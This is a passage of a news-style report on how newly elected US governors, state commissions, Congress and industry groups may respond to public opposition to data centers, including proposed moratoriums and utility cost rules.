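The states are likely to act before Congress does. Data Center Watch found that of the 34 winners in governor's races the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Stronger regulation can range from making a site publish its water use to making it pay for new power lines, so the count of 12 is a better measure of how many states might stop construction.

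Democrats won full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, according to the Associated Press. Its list did not include Texas, Ohio or Georgia, so governors there will probably need Republican votes to pass new laws, though they can do some things by executive order, as Abbott did. Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium, but the outgoing governor vetoed it. Pingree's victory removes that obstacle if the new legislature passes the moratorium again.

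Crowley said two days after the election that he was discussing what to propose in Wisconsin. Ideas included making developers disclose more about their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project goes ahead, and protecting utility customers and taxpayers from the cost. In Georgia, Democrats gained a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, giving them their first majority since 1996. The commission regulates utilities, so it can affect who pays for data centers' electricity without a new law.

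Local restrictions were also likely to keep spreading. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before its 21 measures, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stanciuc reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. The country could lose less than that, because developers can move some projects and restrictions often exempt sites already under construction. Texas alone has two large sites under construction, the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly to serve Anthropic.

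In Washington, Democrats gained more power to investigate than to legislate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members if everyone votes, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Democrats have neither, so any federal limit on data centers or AI that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes. But a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Greg Casar, who had introduced the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, called the revolt against data centers an "early tremor" of a much bigger political reaction to AI. The new Congress takes office in January 2027.

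OpenAI responded on November 5 with a list of commitments to the communities where it develops data centers, and asked federal, state and local officials to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". The request is compatible with OpenAI's commercial interest, because a company that needs permits in many states has good reason to prefer one predictable set of rules to a moratorium. The commitments are voluntary, like the ratepayer pledge at the White House.

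The Data Center Coalition agreed that developers must keep trying to earn the trust of officials and residents. Dan Diorio of the coalition expected the winners to try to deliver the moratoriums they had promised, and warned that communities would then lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Voters in Wilmington, Ashville and Oregon had turned down offers of that kind for specific projects.
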